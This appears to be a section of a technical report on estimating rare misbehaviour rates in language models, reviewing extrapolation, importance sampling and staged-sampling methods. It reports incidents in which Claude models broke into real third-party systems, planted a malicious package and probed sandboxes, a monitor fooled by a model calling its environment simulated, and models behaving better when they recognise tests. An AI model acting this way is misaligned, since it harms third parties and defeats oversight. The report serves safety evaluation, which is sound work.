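Model A fails with probability one in 100,000 on every input. Model B always fails on one input in 100,000 and never fails on any other. Both have the same average rate, and both would cause about 100 episodes a day in the hypothetical deployment. A tester now picks 1,000 inputs at random and samples each model 100 times on each input, or 100,000 times in all. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

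- for Model A, 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%;
- for Model B, 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 1%.

The exponent for Model B is 1,000 because each input either always fails or always passes, so the 99 repeats add nothing. The n in the rule of three is therefore also 1,000, and a test with no failures gives an upper limit of 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the true rate. Testing 100,000 different inputs once each would have used the same number of samples and given, for either model, a 63% chance of finding a failure.

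The models also differ after release. Someone trying to make Model A misbehave needs 100,000 attempts on average, but an attacker who finds one of Model B's triggering inputs can produce the failure on demand. Even without an attacker, if a company's daily report happens to contain a triggering phrase, Model B will fail on that report every day, while almost all other users never see a failure.

Real models fall somewhere between A and B. For example, the recipe-trained models of Dubiński and colleagues gave misaligned answers to some sea-themed questions but none to general ones. Repeating the general questions would have helped little. Repetition does help when a model fails on a question only occasionally. If a question draws a bad answer 1% of the time, asking it a hundred times has a 63% chance of producing at least one.

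### Why a test can report too low a rate

A test can understate the real rate of misbehaviour for three reasons, and only one of them goes away when the test gets larger.

The test may have too few runs to reveal a rare failure. The rule of three quantifies this problem, and more runs reduce it. The next section covers methods for estimating failure rates too low for the test to detect, without observing a failure.

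The inputs may also differ from those in real use. Suppose that a test covers 99% of the deployment distribution, that the model never misbehaves there, and that it misbehaves once in 1,000 runs on the remaining 1%. The overall rate is

p = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000,

or 100 episodes a day. The test will report zero however many runs it includes, because it never samples the part where the failures are. The Alignment Research Center gives two reasons to expect such gaps. Users may try inputs that testers never thought of, and some may deliberately search for harmful ones with more resources than the testers had.

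Finally, the model may recognise the test and behave better. If it does so in a share a of test runs, the rate in the test is only (1 − a) × p, and the limit after n clean runs rises to

3 ÷ (n × (1 − a)).

If a is 99%, establishing an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate takes 300 million clean runs instead of 3 million, and if a is 100%, no number of runs is enough. Replaying real conversations helps, since models rarely mention being tested in them, as the previous section described. The Alignment Research Center expects that even a model that deliberately deceives its testers would sometimes mistake a test for real use, but perhaps too rarely for testers to catch it.

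### What Anthropic's tests missed

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems shows how these problems arise in practice. The company had disclosed three incidents in July and later found a fourth. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret text.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.
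- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, which had almost the same name. It did so in four separate runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down. It then broke into a system that belonged to someone else, and stopped once it recognised the name of a real company.
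- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It went on to break into a third party's machine.

Anthropic had seen milder forms of this behaviour before, including Claude Mythos Preview's searches for passwords. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices after earlier calling the practice unethical. But the audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the incidents. Anthropic says it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Running the existing tests more times would not have covered this kind of input.

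The assessment also describes a case in which test scores did not clearly show a change that probably mattered. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that taught it to respect boundaries, some of which rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. The second version did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable. The company now believes that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned than its later models.

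After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations of similar situations. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task lay outside the permitted scope. In another, the model could not finish a task, such as a software or data engineering job, without probing or breaking out of its sandbox (the isolated environment where it runs). For six of the eight models tested, the table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

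| Model | Severely harmful act in capture-the-flag | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Severely harmful acts included planting a malicious package, deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system. A third simulation copied parts of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs.

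These percentages come from scenarios in which an automated auditor actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, so they are not rates for real use. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in deployment. In the first section's notation, the simulations measure the elicitation probability q(x) for a few contexts, but the expected number of episodes also depends on the frequency D(x) of those contexts. In the hypothetical deployment, Mythos 5 would cause about eight severe episodes a day if such a situation came up once in a million runs (an invented figure), and about three a year if it came up once in a billion.

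Recognising a test also had the opposite effect from the one researchers usually worry about. In the capture-the-flag simulation, every model that did severe harm had first stated that at least some of what it was dealing with was fake. This was true in the simulation, so the rates may overstate how often the models would do such harm if they knew the consequences were real. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 was wrong about this and attacked real people's systems.

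Test results also depend on how the evidence is presented. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly identified only about 1% as real. A test consisting of short, separate questions would therefore have made Mythos 5 look able to tell the real internet from a simulation.

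A single good outcome is also weak evidence. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. But Anthropic then re-ran the model from that point many times, and it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns.

A monitor that checks for misbehaviour can fail in the same situations as the model. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A scan that relied on this monitor could have missed one of the worst known episodes.

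Anthropic concludes that nobody yet knows how to build alignment evaluations that accurately represent a model's behaviour in deployment. It is adding tests that run for thousands of turns, tasks that are impossible as written, and settings with several agents. It expects auditing to become harder as models improve. It also thinks this misaligned behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

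### What prior knowledge can add

Besides its test results, a developer knows how it trained the model and how earlier models behaved. The limit of 3/n leaves out this evidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, an article on estimating the rate of events that have not yet happened, recommends using all the available information because "it is better to be candid than conservative". It also warns that a deliberately cautious limit can backfire when someone uses it in a later calculation.

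Bayes' rule combines prior knowledge with a test result. It multiplies the initial probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed result under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. Suppose a model is either good, with a rate of one in 10 million (one episode a day in the hypothetical deployment), or bad, with a rate of one in 10,000 (1,000 episodes a day). Based on its experience with earlier models, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is bad.

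The model now passes 10,000 test runs without an episode. A good model would do this 99.9% of the time and a bad one 36.8% of the time, so the probability that the model is bad falls to

(0.10 × 0.368) ÷ (0.10 × 0.368 + 0.90 × 0.999) ≈ 3.9%.

The expected number of episodes is then 0.039 × 1,000 + 0.961 × 1, or about 40 a day, far below the 3,000 that the rule of three allows. The numbers are invented, but a developer with good grounds for its initial 10% would be right to use the lower figure.

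However, the figure of 40 combines a 96% chance of one episode a day with a 4% chance of 1,000. A developer who reported only a 95% upper limit, calculated from these probabilities, could honestly say "one episode a day" and leave out the 4% chance of 1,000 episodes, which accounts for nearly all of the expected harm.

The answer also depends heavily on the initial probability, as the next table shows.

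| Initial probability that the model is bad | Expected episodes a day before the test | After 10,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 5 |
| 10% | 101 | 40 |
| 50% | 501 | 270 |

In every row, the test reduces the expected number by about half, while the choice of starting point changes it by a factor of more than 50. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in their 1993 paper. In their example, an observer who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure can conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours only if they already believed the chance was 46%. If an observer starts with no view about the failure rate, any period without a failure should lead them to expect only an even chance of another period of the same length. After 10,000 runs without a failure, that means an even chance of another 10,000, which take about a minute and a half in the hypothetical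 deployment.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to the same mailing list as Bishop's, reports that researchers reached a similar conclusion when they repeated Kalra and Paddock's analysis with prior confidence included. They thought this approach more realistic, since nobody would build a self-driving car without taking precautions, but strong claims were still hard to prove and depended heavily on the initial confidence. That confidence always includes some doubt, which can dominate the result. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines an expert who is uncertain about a reliability claim. If the expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 10 million runs, and the remaining 1% of doubt allows any failure rate, including failure on every run, the average failure rate could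 be as high as about 1%. Clean tests quickly rule out that the system always fails. After 10,000 clean runs, the worst remaining doubt is a failure rate of about one in 10,000, which is why the bad model in the example has that rate.

Evidence from earlier models is useful only to the extent that the new model resembles them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase alignment risk. A Redwood post also sets out an argument, based mainly on prior knowledge, that current assessments are not critical because models at that level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. Neither claim is about Mythos 5, and the incidents don't refute either one. But someone who had predicted Mythos 5's behaviour from earlier models would have been too optimistic. In the capture-the-flag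 simulation, its rate of severe harm was twice that of Opus 4.8 and the highest of the eight models Anthropic tested.

The calculation fails if the bad model recognises tests and behaves well in them. Clean runs are then as likely from a bad model as from a good one, so they are no evidence either way. The probability that the model is bad stays at 10%, and the expected number of episodes stays at 101 a day, whether the test has 10,000 runs or 10 million.

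## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

A test without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but for any test a developer can realistically run, that limit is far above the rates that matter in a large deployment. Researchers have tried to learn more from the same number of runs by extrapolating from the test inputs that came closest to causing a failure, sampling from a less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference, approaching a severe failure through milder ones, or studying the model's internal calculations without looking for a failure.

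### Extrapolating from the most dangerous test inputs

An input's elicitation probability is the chance that a model's reply to it shows a given behaviour. This probability varies between inputs and can be tiny without being zero, but a single sampled reply shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time. Jones and colleagues measure the probability for every input in a test and use the highest values to predict the maximum among many more inputs.

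Sampling thousands of replies to every input would take a lot of compute, so researchers mostly multiply together the probabilities the model gives to each successive token (a word or part of a word) in a particular reply. This gives the exact chance of that reply, however small, without any sampling.

The method then has four steps. All logarithms here are natural logarithms.

1. Convert each input's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score is −2.2 for a p of 0.0001, 0.4 for a p of 0.5 and 2.3 for a p of 0.9.
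2. Take the ten inputs with the highest scores. For each one, work out S, the share of all test inputs that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line through these ten points, log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer inputs have higher scores.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score to expect from the most dangerous of n inputs, and convert this score back into a probability.

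The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding ψ is

1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)),

where μ and β are constants. For large ψ this is almost exactly e^(−(ψ − μ)/β), and the logarithm of that expression is a straight line. The theory does not say that the Gumbel distribution is the right one of the three. The researchers chose it by analogy with training, where a model's error falls as a power of the amount of computation, and they then checked whether it fitted.

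Setting S to 1/n and undoing the score gives

−log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Since a is negative, −log p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 inputs, and p is 0.0001 for the top 1-in-100 input and 0.001 for the top 1-in-1,000 input. −log p has then fallen by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, and the method assumes it will fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in n.

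| Rank of the input | −log p | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.006 | Extrapolated |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 | Extrapolated |
| Top 1 in 1 million | 2.91 | 0.05 | Extrapolated |
| Top 1 in 10 million | 2.19 | 0.11 | Extrapolated |

In the hypothetical deployment of 10 million runs a day, the most dangerous input on a typical day would cause a failure about 11% of the time. Adding up the whole curve gives an average rate of about 5.5 failures per million runs, or 55 a day, even if the other 99% of inputs never cause a failure. The test of 1,000 inputs, with one reply to each, would have had a 0.5% chance of showing any failures.

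About 24 of the 55 episodes come from inputs between the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 1,000, which are common but very rarely cause a failure. Only about 12 come from the most extreme inputs, the top 1 in 10,000.

### How accurate the extrapolations were

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The last row of the table shows it for n = 10 million. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the invented example, about one query in 100,000 exceeds a threshold of 0.02. *Aggregate risk*, as in the first section, is the chance of at least one failure among n queries.

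The main experiment was about misuse. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers measured the chance that each query would produce a particular harmful reply, or a key word in it, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the versions of both models before safety training. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast risk across 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and across 500,000 for aggregate risk.

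A second experiment was about misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions), each giving the model a different job and personality. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one of two options was to seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy its own weights or other important information elsewhere.

For comparison, the researchers used a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. They measured the average errors on a logarithmic scale, but the table shows them as factors. A factor of 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

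| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 50 | 250 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | 6 | 11,000 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 320 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,600 |

The bell curve predicted behaviour frequency poorly and got worse with more data, probably because ordinary queries determine its shape. It also underestimated the worst-query risk for misuse in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

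The line's forecasts of worst-query risk for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of 50, which is large by comparison. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. However, the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error was below 0.02.

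The small errors for misaligned actions grew in the cases where a developer would need a forecast, when no system prompt in the test made the model more likely than not to choose the misaligned answer. In those cases, the typical error for worst-query risk rose to a factor of about 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the bell curve. When the researchers averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. They also caution that a model's answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

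The chance of one exact reply is a poor estimate of the chance of any harmful reply, since a model can word the same information in many ways. The researchers therefore repeated the misuse experiment by sampling 100 or more replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counting those that contained the key word. The forecasts of worst-query risk were again close, typically off by a factor of 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

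The method's main assumption is that the ten most dangerous test inputs belong to the same tail as the inputs that will cause failures after release. Model B in the previous section, which always fails on one input in 100,000 and never on any other, breaks this assumption. Unless the test includes a triggering input, every elicitation probability is zero and there is nothing to extrapolate from. The method suits failures whose probability varies gradually across inputs.

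The ten points also vary by chance from one test to another, so the line through them does too. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000), while a forecast from 1,000 test inputs to one day of the hypothetical deployment covers four. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but they lacked the resources to test this.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

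A reliable estimate of the elicitation probability for a single input can take thousands of samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). When each model gave only its most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully, so they looked equally safe. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

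To avoid taking so many samples, the researchers use *importance sampling*. They sample from a modified model that gives harmful replies often, and then count each harmful reply in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it. The estimate for an input is the average, over all sampled replies x, of

h(x) × P(x) ÷ Q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if a judge (another language model) considers the reply harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the original model's probability of giving that reply, and Q(x) is the modified model's probability.

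Suppose, with invented numbers, that the modified model gives a harmful reply one time in five and is 2,000 times more likely than the original to give each of these replies. About 100 of 500 samples from the modified model will be harmful, and each is given a weight of 1/2,000. The estimated rate for the original model is 100 × (1/2,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would have had about a 5% chance of producing at least one harmful reply.

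Angell and colleagues create the modified model by *activation steering*, which takes no further training. They record the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) for a set of safe examples and a set of unsafe ones, average each set, and subtract the safe average from the unsafe one. Adding the resulting direction to the activations while the model writes makes unsafe replies more likely.

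Steering too hard makes the estimate worse. The modified model then gives replies that the original would almost never give, and these get almost no weight in the average. A harmful reply that is typical of the original may turn up only once, with a very large weight, and distort the average. The researchers keep the two models similar by mixing their probabilities at every token, or by letting the modified model write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest. They choose the steering strength and other settings on a tenth of the requests, then use them for all the requests.

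The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for the same accuracy, and it estimated rates of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples. It also worked for two kinds of misbehaviour that users had not asked for, flattering agreement and invented facts. The tests for each used 20 innocent but leading questions and two models. The method had the largest advantage over direct sampling for the rarest misbehaviour.

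These results were checked against 10,000 direct samples. At a rate of one in 10,000, those samples contain a single harmful reply on average, so the check is unreliable at that rate or below. Nobody has checked the researchers' much lower estimates, including one of five in a trillion.

The method needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. The judge's mistakes also affect the estimates, and Angell and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm that the judge does not recognise. The experiments covered only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. The researchers describe how to extend the method to longer conversations, but that would require a simulated user and a ratio P/Q for every turn. Because the ratios multiply, small differences between the two models would compound over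 a conversation.

Importance sampling estimates how often a model fails on a given input, and extrapolation estimates how much worse the worst inputs are than those tested. The two methods can work together. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each and estimated the failure rate for all 7,725 versions. From 30% of the versions, they accurately predicted the probability that the highest failure rate among the other 70% would exceed a given level.

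### Sampling the inputs on which a model tends to fail

The same reweighting can apply to inputs instead of replies. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* to estimate how often models get easy school mathematics problems wrong. They turned each problem into a template with interchangeable names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions.

The failures clustered heavily around particular values. In a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, came from versions with the fraction 2/7. In another problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 86% of its errors when one particular number was 1. The clustering became stronger when the researchers took a majority vote over several answers, because voting removes occasional errors and leaves repeated ones.

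Kim and colleagues find such clusters with the *cross-entropy method*. They sample versions at random, keep those on which the model fails, and adjust the sampling to favour the names and numbers in those versions. After several rounds, most samples come from the clusters. If the adjusted sampling picks a version 50 times as often as random sampling would, a failure on it counts as 1/50 of a failure.

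In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling to reach the same precision. It also distinguished between models that ordinary benchmarks could not tell apart. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time.

"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000, but the measured failure rates were between about one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The method needs some failures to learn from, and the researchers left out combinations of model and template where failures were too rare to study. The failures were ordinary errors rather than misaligned behaviour. If misaligned episodes cluster in the same way, the clusters would be very hard to detect until somebody found one, after which they would be easy to sample.

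### Approaching a severe failure in stages

A one-in-1,000 event is hard to observe directly, but it may be the result of three one-in-10 events, each of which is easy to observe. Methods known as *sequential Monte Carlo* use this idea. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply it to language models in a system called RareTrap. For a series of increasingly severe events F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ, where each can happen only if the previous one has,

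P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁).

The researchers studied two ways a model can waste computing power, by writing extremely long replies and by repeating itself within a reply. For example, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to high reasoning effort, would write a reply of at least 20,000 tokens.

1. They sent the model 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 878 tokens.
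2. Starting from the 100 prompts behind those replies, they made small random changes to obtain 900 more prompts, and rejected any change that brought the reply below 878 tokens. The longest tenth of the replies in this new set had at least 1,719 tokens.
3. They did the same again from 1,719 tokens, and the threshold rose to 8,118.
4. In the final set, where every reply had at least 8,118 tokens, about a third reached 20,000.

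The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000, and it took 3,700 prompts in total. Direct sampling with 3,700 prompts would have produced about one such reply on average, which is too few for a good estimate.

Each further stage takes 900 prompts and reaches events ten times rarer. In principle, 8,200 prompts would be enough to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion event, while direct sampling would need 3 billion, by the rule of three, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But the lowest rate that Eshra and colleagues report is about 2.3 in 10,000. They compared their estimates with direct sampling in four cases and found good agreement, but they make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates. Their headline figure of 200 evaluations applies only to events with a probability of at least 10%, which don't need the further stages.

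Small random changes are difficult to make to text because there is no natural halfway point between two words. RareTrap represents each prompt as 200 random numbers, which a fixed formula turns into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of another model, called the surrogate. A small change to the numbers changes only some of the tokens. The method doesn't need access to the internals of the model under test, so it works through an ordinary commercial interface.

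However, the prompts are random strings of tokens that look nothing like what people write. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Replacing one surrogate with another also changed the estimates for the same model and behaviour by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures are "controlled reference measures, not … estimates of deployment prevalence". The figures are more useful for comparing models on identical prompts. Among ten open-weight models tested with the same surrogate, the rate of overlong replies ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

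The method also needs a scale on which milder events lead up to the severe one. Reply length is such a scale, since a reply must pass 8,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000. Sabotage has no equally obvious scale. A monitor's suspicion score might work, but only if contexts in which a model looks slightly suspicious are close to those in which it does something seriously wrong. If a model behaves perfectly until it meets a trigger, the scores won't guide the search.

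### Estimating without finding a failure

A model that hides its intentions would be the hardest case for all these methods, because it would avoid misbehaving on any input it suspected was a test. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding any input that causes it.

The proposal starts by treating testers' search for a bad input as a random process that has some probability of finding one. That probability might be one in a trillion, in which case the testers will almost certainly find nothing, but it is still a definite number that somebody could in principle calculate from the network.

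A small logic puzzle from the Alignment Research Center illustrates such a calculation. The puzzle has five true-or-false variables and three conditions. Each condition involves three variables and fails for exactly one of their eight possible combinations, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. If the conditions were independent, a random assignment would satisfy all three with probability (7/8)³, or about 67%. This estimate can be made without testing any assignments, and it is close to the true figure of 62.5% (20 of 32 assignments).

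For a neural network, the simplest version of the proposal works layer by layer. The researcher joins the model to a catastrophe detector, a second network that classifies outputs as catastrophic or not, and treats the two as one network. The researcher describes the likely activations in the first layer with a bell-shaped distribution, then uses it to calculate the bell-shaped distribution that best fits the next layer's activations. This step is repeated up to the last layer, where the distribution gives the probability of a catastrophe.

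The center itself considers this version fundamentally flawed, because each step discards information about how the network computed the activations. In its example, one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers match. They always do, but the layer-by-layer method has discarded the connection between them, so it treats them as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

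The Alignment Research Center also accepts that accurate estimates for arbitrary networks are probably computationally infeasible, but argues that detecting a deceptive model would take much less accuracy. A harmless model would practically never cause a catastrophe by accident, so even a rough estimate could distinguish it from a model that sometimes chooses to cause one. This depends on a good catastrophe detector, which nobody yet knows how to build. If the detector is a weaker model, a stronger model might find harmful actions that the detector has no chance of recognising, and the estimate would miss them.

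### Tests on very small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared such methods with importance sampling. They used language models with only one, two or four layers, so small that they could find the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The rare event was the model outputting one particular token, which had a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

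The importance sampling methods used the network's gradients, which show how a change to the input would affect the output, to find inputs that made the chosen token more likely. The alternative, *activation extrapolation*, estimates the probability of the rare output from ordinary inputs. In its best-known form, the researcher runs the model on random inputs and splits each input's final activations into a part that favours the chosen token and a remainder. Pairing every first part with every remainder turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 samples become about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share of artificial samples for which the model would choose the token.

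Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling beat activation extrapolation. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton worked, says its approach had not yet surpassed importance sampling in its experiments. Wu and Hilton still consider activation extrapolation worth pursuing, because importance sampling fails whenever it cannot find a bad input. A developer can also train a model to lower its estimated probability of misbehaving. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training. Training against an estimate that needs no bad input could also reduce risks that testers cannot find.

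The pairing trick is valid only if the two parts of the activations are independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the calculation ensures only that the parts are uncorrelated, a weaker condition. Language models' activations contain extreme outliers, and in practice the trick overestimates the probability of rare events. They instead use staged sampling, as RareTrap does, but on activations rather than prompts. This avoids searching through text, but the accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution describes the real activations.

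Parulekar and Liu also object to how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. A method that finds no failing input returns an estimate of zero, and Wu and Hilton's rule could handle zeros only after adjusting the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application. Parulekar and Liu propose a rule that accepts zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

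That choice affects which method does better. When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, staged sampling did better than pairing on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates count much more, pairing can do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic behaviour might reasonably prefer it.

### How the methods compare

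| Study | Access needed | Lowest rate reached | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Probabilities of particular replies, or many samples per input | The worst of 90,000 queries, from 1,000 or fewer | Queries and system prompts written by a language model |
| Angell and colleagues | Weights | About 1 in 10,000 replies to one request; lower estimates unchecked | Harmful requests from a benchmark, and leading questions |
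| Kim and colleagues | Replies only | About 1 in 4,000 | Mathematics problems made from templates |
| Eshra and colleagues | Replies only | About 1 in 4,300 | Random strings of tokens |
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Weights and activations | 1 in 1 billion, in models of one to four layers | Random tokens drawn by simple rules |

The methods estimate rates as low as one in a billion only in models too small to be useful. For full-sized models, the lowest rates that researchers have checked are around one in 10,000, which would mean 1,000 episodes a day in the hypothetical deployment. OpenAI's replay of real conversations uses no special estimation technique, but it can detect rates as low as one in 200,000 messages, and its inputs are far more realistic.

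Estimates of very low failure rates are hard to check, because the only way to check them is direct sampling, which is possible only when rates are high enough that the estimate was not really needed. A method that works at one in 10,000 may also work at one in 10 million, but its success with common failures is weak evidence of this if the rarest failures have a different cause. For example, extrapolation would go wrong if gradual lapses caused failures at one in 10,000 and a hidden trigger caused them at one in 10 million.

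None of the experiments measured misaligned actions by an agent working on a long task. The closest was the multiple-choice test by Jones and colleagues, in which the model only chose between descriptions of actions.

### Inputs that change after release

These estimates all apply to a fixed set or distribution of inputs, and none of the methods corrects for a change in that distribution. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they note that people may use a model in new settings as its abilities improve.

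A change in how often contexts occur can make an accurate estimate useless even if the model's elicitation probabilities stay the same. If a new product puts a model in a dangerous context 1,000 times as often as before, that context will cause 1,000 times as many episodes.

When Angell and colleagues had the harmful requests slightly reworded, without any attempt at a jailbreak, the estimated failure rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the rate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from an unchecked estimate of five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An attacker who deliberately tries different wordings would find the ones that cause failures faster than chance would.

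The Alignment Research Center suggests widening the test distribution by adding random noise to training inputs or by having other AI systems modify them. The wider distribution is more likely to include dangerous inputs, but these may differ from the ones that occur in practice. A deceptive model could also misbehave only after an event that its testers can't reproduce, such as the solution of a cryptographic puzzle. The center hopes the estimate could account for all the information the model itself has about the inputs it will receive, but how to do this is an unsolved problem.

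As a more practical remedy, Jones and colleagues propose measuring after release as well. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability in real traffic, update the line as new queries arrive, and forecast how much longer the model can run before a failure becomes likely. This would catch gradual changes in use but give little warning of sudden ones, because the line can reflect a new kind of input only after people have begun to send it.

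## How attackers, environments and users bring about dangerous contexts

Attackers, customers and faulty software all shift the mix of contexts a model encounters after release, often towards those where it behaves worst. *Selection* means any process that makes dangerous contexts more common than in a random sample of ordinary use.

### How selection changes the overall rate

Selection changes the frequencies D in the formula for the overall rate, p = Σ D(x) × q(x), but not the elicitation probabilities q.

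Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain context occurs in one of every 10 million ordinary runs, and that the model misbehaves in 8% of the runs where it occurs. In the hypothetical deployment of 10 million runs a day, the context then occurs about once a day, and there is an episode of misbehaviour about every 12 days. If someone sets up a system that creates the same context 10,000 times a day, the deployment has about 800 episodes a day, although the model's weights are the same and the new runs make up only 0.1% of its traffic. A test of a million runs sampled from ordinary use would have had less than a 1% chance of showing an episode.

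Not every change in the mix matters. Write s(x) for the factor by which the frequency of context x changes, so that a context with an s of 10 becomes ten times as common. The new rate is

p′ = Σ D(x) × s(x) × q(x).

The old and new frequencies both add up to one, so the average of s over the old mix is also one, and the formula becomes

p′ = p + Cov(s, q),

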